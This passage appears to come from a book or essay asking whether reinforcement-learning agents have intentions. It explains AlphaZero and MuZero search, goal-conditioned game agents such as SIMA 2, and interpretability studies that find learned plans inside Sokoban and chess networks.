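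More practice helps only if the agent keeps improving, and PPO agents often stop. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows that overly large updates can cause this, so a failure to explore is not always the reason. PPO plays many copies of the game at once, updates the policy from the results, and repeats. If the updates are too large for how noisy the results are, the policy jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling on it. Agents that had stopped improving on a simulated walking task began to improve again when the researchers made the updates smaller.

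Training an agent on more copies of a game at once makes the results less noisy and the updates more conservative. In Kinetix, a simulated physics game, standard agents stopped improving before 10 billion steps, while an agent trained on more than a million copies improved up to a trillion steps. If something similar happens in Craftax, some apparent limits on how far ahead agents could learn to act came from the training set-up.

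### Agents that receive a goal

The agents described so far each had one reward, fixed before training. A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of an outcome along with its observations, and its policy depends on both. In the key-and-treasure game, such an agent could take the key when given a picture of the treasure and take the coin when given a picture of the coin, without changing its network. A table that holds only expected rewards could not do this.

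Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, an agent whose goals are video frames. For example, a person can give Pan a picture of a house with a finished wooden floor, and it tries to recreate that scene. Pantograph, a robotics company, trained Pan mainly on internet video, which contains neither rewards nor a record of which buttons the player pressed.

Pantograph does without rewards by treating a later frame of a video as the goal of the earlier part, a method known as hindsight relabelling. If a player sets out for the treasure but ends up with the coin, the video still shows how to reach the coin. From many such examples, a network can learn roughly how likely a given frame is to appear later in the video, and this likelihood serves as a value. Pan then learns which actions to take from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. According to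 Pantograph, the resulting model can reach goals that it did not see in training.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 takes goals in ordinary language and works from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that it started with a version of Gemini, a general language model, trained it further on recordings of people playing, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and could also carry out instructions in Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its game training. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its announcement, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), that the agent has a short memory and struggles with very long tasks.

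Google DeepMind also states that SIMA 2 can tell a user what it intends to do. This is weaker evidence of intention than it may seem, because SIMA 2 learned to connect words with actions partly from explanations written after the fact. The team took successful stretches of play and had a larger Gemini model write reasoning to match them. SIMA 2's reasoning can still affect what it does. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and went there.

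Some of the SIMA Team's tests of success raise a similar problem. They require the agent to stay still after completing a task, which the team describes as selecting for "more intentional behavior". Stopping at the right moment would suggest that the agent was pursuing the result, but the training examples deliberately included periods of standing still after a task was complete. The agent may therefore have learned only to stop when the screen looks like the end of a task.

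The longest sequence comes from agents that had no special training for Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe how four copies of a general Gemini model defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents received the objective in a single paragraph, with no advice about strategy. Each agent wrote short programs to control its character and read a text report of what happened. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

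Some of what the agents did looks purposeful. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of one another. Dying sent them back to their beds and left the dragon's world empty so that it would reset. Later, one agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and the team spent almost five hours destroying all ten.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and that the run tested whether it could turn that knowledge into working programs. The agents therefore did not acquire their skill mainly by playing. The software also gave them the exact positions of blocks, including those hidden behind rock, so they did not have to interpret a screen. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside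 Goat Simulator 3*, calls real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode". The run is good evidence of what a general language model can do with a stated goal, but weak evidence of what reward within a game produces.

### What the length of a sequence shows

The same behaviour can count as a long or short sequence depending on the unit, so length is not a reliable measure of how far ahead an agent thinks. Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes over 20,000 actions if one counts mouse movements and key presses, but about a dozen steps if one counts the items a player has to obtain. Some methods give agents larger units to work with, in the form of reusable sub-policies called options.

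A long sequence of actions may be a chain of responses, each triggered by the agent's current situation. In the key-and-treasure game, three rules are enough: take the key if there is one, open the door if holding a key, and take the treasure if the door is open. The rule for taking the key doesn't involve the treasure. Each response creates the conditions for the next, so the agent doesn't need to represent where the chain leads. The same method could produce a chain of a thousand steps, especially in a game like Craftax, where the agent can always see what it is carrying and therefore how far it has got.

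Training results support this possibility. Many researchers had expected agents to need a separate planning module for achievements that build on one another. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) found that PPO, which has no such module, outperformed earlier methods that had one. Success on long chains is therefore not enough to show whether a network is planning or following local rules, since PPO's network might have learned to plan internally.

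Montezuma's Revenge begins the same way each time, so an agent could in principle succeed by replaying a memorised list of moves. Craftax generates a new world for each episode, so an agent can't do well there by following a fixed list. It must respond to what it finds, though it could still do so one step at a time.

Long sequences are therefore good evidence that training can select moves for distant results, the first of the four features that matter to accounts of intention. They are much weaker evidence that the agent represents those results when it moves. Changing the game can sometimes show whether it does. Suppose the door in the key-and-treasure game starts open. An agent following the three rules might still pick up the key before going to the treasure, while an agent that worked out how to reach the treasure would leave the key.

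## How agents choose moves by searching ahead with a model

An agent that leaves the key behind because the door is already open must be able to predict where its moves lead. Some agents are designed to do this. DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Before each move, it tries out possible continuations on an internal copy of the game and compares the results. This planning is written into the program's code, so we can tell that AlphaZero plans without examining its network. That makes it a good test case for accounts of intention that require a represented future outcome to guide the present move.

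### How the search works

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The move probabilities, called the prior, are a quick guess at which moves are worth examining. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tests the guess by following moves and replies.

The search builds a tree of positions from the current one by running many short simulations. Each simulation selects a path down the tree, one move at a time, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search adds that position, and the network evaluates it. The search then backs up the evaluation by updating the average result of every move along the path. It reverses the sign at each step back, because a position worth 0.5 to one player is worth −0.5 to the other. If a path ends in checkmate, the search uses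 the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

At each step down the tree, the search selects the move with the highest score:

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's prior for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as n grows. As *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) explains, the search at first prefers moves with a high prior and few visits, and in the long run prefers moves with good results.

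Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.7, and the search has tried it once, with a result of −0.4. Move B has a prior of 0.3 and is untried, so its Q counts as 0. The scores are:

A: −0.4 + 0.7 × √1/(1 + 1) = −0.05

B: 0 + 0.3 × √1/(1 + 0) = 0.3

The search tries B next, although the network gave A more than twice the probability. If B returns 0.5, the scores become about 0.09 for A and 0.71 for B, so the search tries B again. If B keeps returning 0.5, the search tries it eight times before A's score overtakes B's. If A then returns −0.4 again, the search goes back to B.

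Programs differ in the details. The chess program in Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) sets c to 1.5 and gives each untried move a starting value based on a reduced version of the position's estimated value instead of 0.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. In the example, that is B, which it chose in eight of the ten tries. The count is more reliable than the average, because a move can have a high average after one or two lucky results. The program then keeps the part of the tree below the move it played, discards the rest, and searches again on its next turn.

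AlphaZero's neural network makes its search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games they played.

### How searching improves the policy

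AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, so its first priors and estimates are useless. It learns by playing against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. After a game, training moves the estimate for each position towards the actual result, and the prior for each move towards the share of tries the search gave it. In the example, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search tried A twice and B eight times. Training would therefore shift the prior towards B.

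The next search from a similar position can then use more of its simulations on B and look further ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets, and training on them improves later searches. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search so that self-play doesn't settle too early on a few moves. For chess, it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors and no human games.

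Search can also assign credit for a distant reward sooner than temporal-difference learning can. In the key-and-treasure game, an agent using Q-learning had to reach the treasure three times before the key's value overtook the coin's. An agent that knows the rules and searches three moves ahead can find the treasure and calculate that taking the key is worth 8.1 before making its first real move.

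Moves that an agent first finds by searching can later become something like habits. Braun gives the example of a network that ranks a move first because it wins a pawn. The search finds that the opponent then has a dangerous reply, and it shifts its visits to a safer move. After training on enough such positions, the network may rank the safer move first without any search. An observer who sees only the move therefore can't tell whether it came from looking ahead now or from having looked ahead in earlier games.

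### Searching in a learned model

AlphaZero's programmers give it the rules of each game. It uses them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves, and recognise and score finished games. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

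MuZero turns its recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. A learned function takes this hidden state and a possible move, and produces a new hidden state and a predicted reward. Another function gives the priors and the estimated value for any hidden state. The search works much as before, except that it steps through hidden states instead of board positions. During training, MuZero makes predictions for five moves ahead, and the learning rule compares them with the rewards, the later results and the move proportions from the search.

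This training only requires a hidden state to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, so the state need not resemble the game. In the key-and-treasure game, the state that MuZero reaches after three imagined moves has to yield a reward of 10, but it need not distinguish a treasure chest from another prize worth 10. MuZero may therefore represent less of the outcome than "a model of the game" suggests. It still differs from a table of values, because it predicts the reward of each imagined step separately and combines these predictions when it chooses a move.

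MuZero's learned model also has a limited range. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested this by removing the learned priors, so that the search began with no preference among moves. Search with the learned model then failed completely in both Lunar Lander, a landing simulation, and the Atari game Breakout. In a simple balancing task it worked to some degree, but much less well than search with the true rules. This is probably because the model learned from the moves MuZero's policy already makes, and so is accurate mostly for those kinds of moves.

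### Playing with and without search

Braun's chess program gives a direct measure of how much search adds. Braun trained a small network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then played the network against Stockfish set to several fixed strengths. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Simulations per move | Rating |
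|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network is identical in every row, so the gain of almost 1,600 points comes from search. Half of that gain comes from the first hundred simulations. This program therefore has to look ahead during the game to choose most of its moves as well as it does.

The comparison somewhat favours search, because Braun trained the network to guide a search rather than to play alone. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes larger chess networks that reach human master strength without searching. The strongest learned by imitating the visit counts of a search like AlphaZero's. Ratings for such networks vary with the opposition. One is rated 2,895 against people in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs.

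In many other games, search matters mainly during training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban and a small version of Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full system got 100%. An agent that looked only one step ahead to set its training targets, and chose its moves without search, had a median score of 46.7%. An agent that searched throughout training but not in the final test had a median score of 90.3%. Searching in the final test as well added only about 10 points, and it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

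The Sokoban result is surprising because the game seems to require planning. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, don't fully test sophisticated reasoning. Schrittwieser and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from Atari, where MuZero still played well when it chose moves from its policy alone. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. The network may have stored many good responses, or it may have learned to do some searching of its own.

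These results complicate the claim that a searching agent moves as it does because of what it predicts. In Go, removing the search makes play much worse, so the predictions clearly matter. In most of the other tasks, the agent would usually do about as well without them. The search can still matter there as a check. Someone who looks both ways before crossing an empty road crosses just as they would have without looking, but would have stopped if a car had been coming.

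### Acting for reasons

Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* assumes that agency takes a range of forms. Butlin credits ordinary artificial reinforcement learners with minimal agency, and places those that search forward through a model a step higher, with what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience is that people and other animals are reinforcement learners too.

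Butlin's 2022 article, which explains minimal agency as learned instrumental behaviour, uses the R-Max algorithm to show how search differs from simpler methods. R-Max has a model made up of two tables, one of what follows each action and one of the rewards. It calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence. Butlin calls this use of the model reasoning. Q-learning, one of the simpler methods, instead carries information about reward backwards through past sequences.

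Showing that an agent reasons does not yet show that it acts for reasons. On a common view, a reason for an action is a consideration that counts in favour of it, and a person acts for that reason if they take it into account and act because of it. Suppose an agent with an accurate model searches ahead in the key-and-treasure game. It predicts that taking the key will let it open the door and reach the treasure, which is worth 10. Given what the agent is trying to maximise, these predictions count in favour of taking the key, and they also cause it to take the key.

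If someone empties the chest and the model includes this change, the search returns 0 for the route through the door, and the agent takes the coin without further training. The agent with a table would need more training first. The searching agent also comes much closer to meeting the conditions of a causal belief–desire account. Its predictions play the part of a belief about where the action leads, its reward plays the part of a desire, and together they produce the move.

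In practice the chain of predictions is often incomplete. Near the start of a chess game, hardly any simulation reaches checkmate, so the network estimates the value of the position where the simulation stops, using what it learned from past games. AlphaZero then chooses an opening move because it leads to positions with high values, and those values are no easier to break down into reasons than the entries in a table. This doesn't rule out intention, since human players also stop calculating and judge that a position looks good. But it means that search adds some moves of lookahead to the learned values and does not replace them.

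On Butlin's view, a system can compare possible futures without being an agent. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before they output one. Butlin doesn't count them as agents, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on what they will receive next. Butlin also excludes a program that only plans with a model supplied by its programmer, because it learns nothing. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, but it learned its priors and values by playing, so this second exclusion doesn't apply to it.

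A more recent proposal makes modelling central to agency itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that agents have a "super-explanatory" property, one that accounts for the other features they share. This property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, including what would happen if one did something that one may never do. The definition deliberately covers both natural and artificial agents.

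AlphaZero fits the proposal well, since it never plays most of the lines it examines. An agent with a table of values fits badly, because the entries for actions it never takes contain only amounts of reward. The proposal therefore seems to place the boundary of agency close to Butlin's boundary between minimal agency and action for reasons. Both papers support this distinction, which matters more for the question of intention than the choice of word.

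MuZero is harder to classify under this definition. It predicts rewards and values for actions it doesn't take, but not necessarily any other feature of the outcome, and its predictions can be inaccurate for actions its policy would rarely choose. If agency requires counterfactual models, the degree to which MuZero is an agent depends on how detailed and accurate those models have to be.

### Whose reasoning it is

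Programmers wrote AlphaZero's rules for selecting moves to explore, averaging results and making the final choice, and they supplied the rules of the game. A critic could say that any reasoning in the search is theirs. Butlin's own example of a maze robot seems to support this, because Butlin denies that the robot is an agent at all if its programmer wrote out its route.

The robot's programmer chose every turn, whereas AlphaZero's programmers chose a general procedure that contains no chess moves. The learned network and the search determine which move it favours in a given position. MuZero weakens the objection further because it also learns its model. Besides, people get their basic capacity to reason from evolution and upbringing, and nobody concludes from this that their reasons belong to someone else.

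This reply works for particular moves, but AlphaZero still cannot revise how it deliberates. In training it ran 800 simulations for every move, whether the move was an obvious recapture or the most critical of the game. A person who keeps losing to the same kind of trap can decide to check for it, or to take more time in sharp positions. Training improves the guesses that AlphaZero's search uses, but it doesn't change the search procedure the programmers wrote. Anyone who thinks that acting for reasons requires some control over one's own reasoning will not accept that AlphaZero acts for reasons. An agent that had learned to search inside its network would be a better candidate, since no programmer would have written its search procedure.

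### A goal the agent cannot question

The other objection is that people can at least sometimes ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and AlphaZero cannot. It counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its search uses this scale to compare lines of play but has no way to assess the scale itself. If the programmers swapped the numbers for winning and losing and retrained it, it would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

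A defender can answer that most reasons concern the means to an end. A hungry person who crosses the street to a bakery has a reason to cross, even if they have never asked whether hunger is worth satisfying. David Hume held that reason never sets our ultimate ends. An agent with a fixed end can also have an intention, in the sense of a purpose with which it acts, because this depends on what the move is for, not on whether the agent could have adopted another purpose.

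AlphaZero's search separates ends from means in a way that a table of values does not. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero takes the result from the rules, and it values every earlier position for the results that position is likely to lead to. MuZero blurs this distinction in board games because its search uses the learned value for finished positions too.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that systems become more agentive partly through mechanisms that keep their representations consistent and give their behaviour unity of purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. AlphaZero achieves unity of purpose easily because it has a single fixed goal and never has to reconcile competing aims. But the parts of such a system can still conflict. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the policy and relied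 on estimated values, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. They attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the value estimates, which are least reliable for moves the policy rarely makes.

The defence leaves open whether the fixed number amounts to a desire. Davidson's broad notion of desire covers almost any attitude that inclines a person towards an action, so a state that reliably steers the search towards winning might qualify. Quinn argues that such a state isn't enough to give someone a reason, using the example of Radioman, who turns on radios without seeing any good in it. If Quinn is right, AlphaZero has something like the belief that a belief–desire account requires, but nothing in its search supplies the desire.

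## Plans inside a network trained without a model

Model-free training does not provide a search procedure like AlphaZero's, so a model-free agent can plan only if its network has learned to. The most detailed evidence that this can happen comes from the game Sokoban, where researchers have found an agent's future moves stored inside its network and changed its route by altering them.

Sokoban suits this research because players cannot take back a push. A box against a wall can only slide along it, so if there is no target along that wall, the player has lost the level. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested them on different ones, so memorised solutions would not have helped.

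Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. In the version Bush and colleagues studied, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid. To update the numbers for a square, a layer combines information from that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move. Nothing in this design is specific to boxes or routes, and the network is never trained to predict what the board will look like next.

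### What the agent's play suggested

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They did not want a definition that excluded a network because of its inner workings if it imitated a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time to think.

The DRC agent did well on all three. After a billion steps of training it solved 99% of unfamiliar levels, while an agent whose recurrent memory was not laid out as a grid solved 74%. The DRC agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

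To test whether the trained agent used extra thinking time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running on the unchanged board. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row. The agent with the ordinary memory did not improve.

This result is some evidence of planning, because an agent that simply reacted to the board would gain nothing from looking at the same board for longer. But the extra time could also help a network that relies on rules of thumb. Each update mostly moves information by one square, so information about a distant wall takes several updates to reach the squares where it matters, and the network could choose better moves once it arrived. Behaviour alone could not distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters for any account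 of intention that requires a represented plan.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They first had to guess what form a plan might take, and proposed that the network gives each square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never".

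They then trained probes to read these labels from the network's memory. For each possible label, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers for a square by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can compute very little itself. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers recorded 3,000 complete episodes to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them.

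The probes were far more accurate than similar ones that read the board directly, which matters because the board itself contains clues about where the agent will go. Letting a probe also read the neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square. When drawn as arrows, the labels usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although sometimes an arrow was missing.

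Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes. Over these passes, the labels they read from the network increasingly matched what the agent later did. This match measures how far the plan had settled rather than how good it was. But they also tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose labels the probes could read more accurately tended to gain more from extra thinking time. The stored routes are therefore a plausible source of the improvement that Guez and colleagues had found.

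### Changing the plan

A network might contain a forecast of its own behaviour without using it. To test whether this network uses its forecast, Bush and colleagues changed the labels it gives to squares. Each probe has 32 weights for "never", for example, and adding these to the network's memory for a square makes the network represent that square as one the agent will never enter.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and added one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added numbers of similar size taken from random probes.

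| Layer altered | Agent route: trained probe | Agent route: random probe | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely, so simply disturbing the network can be enough to make it take the long way. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, but in the third layer the trained probes did much better than the random ones for both kinds of route.

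The researchers pointed the agent towards the long route only at its first square, so the network had to find the rest of the way. In their example, the arrows read from the network after four steps followed the long route, so the intervention had changed the stored plan as well as the next move. The agent therefore has one of the four features that matter to accounts of intention, a representation of the future that guides its moves.

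### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plans of another DRC agent without probes. The agent's network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers show where a box or the agent will go. In a "box down" channel, for instance, the number is high on squares from which the agent will push a box down.

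Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This allows the network to store two plans for one square. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first box has passed.

The researchers traced how a plan forms on a board with two equally good routes from a box to a target. In this simplified version, the box is in the top left corner of an open area and the target is in the bottom right. Each entry gives the direction in which the agent could push a box from that square.

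| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Box: down or right | Right | Down |
| **Row 2** | Down | (unused) | Down |
| **Row 3** | Right | Right | Target |

The plan starts to form at both the box and the target. On the first passes, the network activates "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also activates "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above the target, since pushing a box in that direction from either square would move it onto the target.

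These fragments then grow towards each other. In column 1, "down" spreads from the box to the square below. Along row 3, "right" spreads backwards from the target to the corner. Weaker connections allow a route to turn, so the two fragments can join in the bottom left. The same happens on the other side, and the network briefly holds two complete routes.

The box can't go both ways, and the channels for different directions are connected so that they suppress each other on the same square. In this network, "down" starts out slightly stronger. By the end of the agent's second step, it has suppressed the other direction on the box's square, and the other route fades. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

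To push the box down, the agent must also get to the square above it. The network's "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel, shifted up by one square, so it marks where the agent has to stand. Other connections then extend a path between the agent and the box.

This bears on whether the agent walks around a box in order to push it. In this network, the walk depends on the planned push, because the box's route determines where the agent has to stand and therefore where it walks. A table of values contains no planned push.

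Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the agent relies on its stored routes. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The agent therefore depends heavily on plans carried over from earlier moves, although this dependence alone doesn't make those plans commitments.

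Their results also suggest some caution about probes. A probe finds whatever predicts an agent's behaviour, including activity that doesn't affect that behaviour. The researchers tried to force a different next move by altering the agent's planned path. This worked 53.2% of the time when they changed the path channels directly, but only 20.7% of the time when they used probes. For planned box pushes, the rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

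### How the network rejects a route

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples. On one board, the arrows first show an obvious but blocked route for a box, then change to a longer route that works. On another, the network changes which target it plans to push a box to. These examples look like evaluation, but a few boards cannot show how often it happens or what causes it.

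Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a cause. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The connections that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it, which weakens the route and allows an alternative to replace it. On one large board, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall, weakened back to the last fork, and was replaced by the route that solved the level. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall.

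The researchers also tested this on 512 levels, looking for places where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, where negative numbers also help the network choose between directions. The test is good evidence that the network can drop a route because of an obstacle further along it.

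It does not show that the network compares how good its workable routes are. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, a short route usually wins because the network finishes building it first. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels do not seem to record how many steps a route will take.

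The network evaluates a plan only by predicting whether a series of pushes is possible and leads to a target, whereas AlphaZero's search gives each line of play a value and compares them. That still seems enough for planning in a modest sense. A person who takes the first workable route home has planned the journey, even if they didn't compare it with other routes.

To extend a route, the network needs some knowledge of how the game works. The connections that extend a "right" route activate the next square to the right, which is where a pushed box would end up. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of the game, although the agent's training was model-free.

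### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that works much like AlphaZero. The researchers switched off the program's search and examined only the network that suggests moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because it was most likely to be looking ahead in those positions.

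In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by running the network on a slightly altered board and copying its activity for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the activity for the square where White's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much smaller effects.

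They also found a component that passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that component to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one line. Disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made the network choose another. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the trace of the fourth was faint and the results varied greatly with the type of position.

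Leela's network is weaker evidence than the DRC agent that reward alone can produce planning, because it learned to imitate the results of an earlier program's searches. Its training data therefore already contained the benefits of looking ahead. The network does show that looking ahead during play is possible without running the search program it learned from.

However, looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network's final choice was different. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, and the network gave a higher value to the position after the correct move in 97% of cases.

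The network mostly replaced sacrifices and other forcing moves with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety in the last layers. They tested this by altering the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

This makes it harder to establish intention from internal evidence. If the network looks ahead to a checkmate but plays a safe move, it did not make that move in order to reach the checkmate, though a researcher who found only the look-ahead could easily conclude that it did. To explain a particular move by a plan, a researcher has to show that the plan affected that move, not just that the network contained the plan or uses such plans on other occasions.

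### What a general agent has to know

The experiments so far concern particular networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents in general. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to work out approximately how its surroundings respond to its actions. This holds however the agent learned.

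Suppose a lever opens a gate on 70% of pulls. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step left first and succeed if the gate opens on at most k of the next 100 pulls, or step right first and succeed if the gate opens on more than k of them. A capable agent will step right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. The experimenter can try different values of k to find where the agent switches, which will be close to 70, and so learn how reliable the lever is from the agent's choices alone.

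Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and P̂ the estimate worked out from the agent's choices. The theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, counting each sub-goal as one step. The failure rate δ (delta) measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate the model one can extract from it. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

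The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, that the agent can observe all of it, and that every situation can be reached from every other. Sokoban breaks the last assumption, since no sequence of moves gets a box out of a corner. The DRC agent also has one fixed task, whereas the theorem is about agents that accept many goals. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the DRC agent must contain a model, and any evidence for one has to come from the experiments.

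*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. The extended result covers agents that choose partly at random and worlds that the agent can only partly observe, and it requires success at far fewer goals. It still assumes that every situation can be reached from every other, so it does not cover games with irreversible mistakes.

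Even where the theorem applies, the agent "contains" a model only in a weak sense. An experimenter could extract a model from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, but an agent that only looked up actions in the table would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. An account of intention that requires a belief to guide the action needs evidence that the agent uses its model. The interventions on the Sokoban and chess networks provide such evidence.

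### Networks shaped like the board

The evidence for learned planning comes from very few games and types of network. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kinds of connections in four more DRC agents that they trained separately, which supports the original findings. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent whose network has no recurrent memory.

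The DRC network and Leela's network both store information about each square of the board in a separate place. This suits games in which a plan is largely a set of routes across a grid. It also lets researchers look for a planned move at the square where it will happen. The agent with an ordinary memory had no such layout. It played Sokoban less well and gained nothing from extra time. Perhaps a suitable layout makes planning easier to learn, but a network without one might also store plans in a form nobody has thought to look for.

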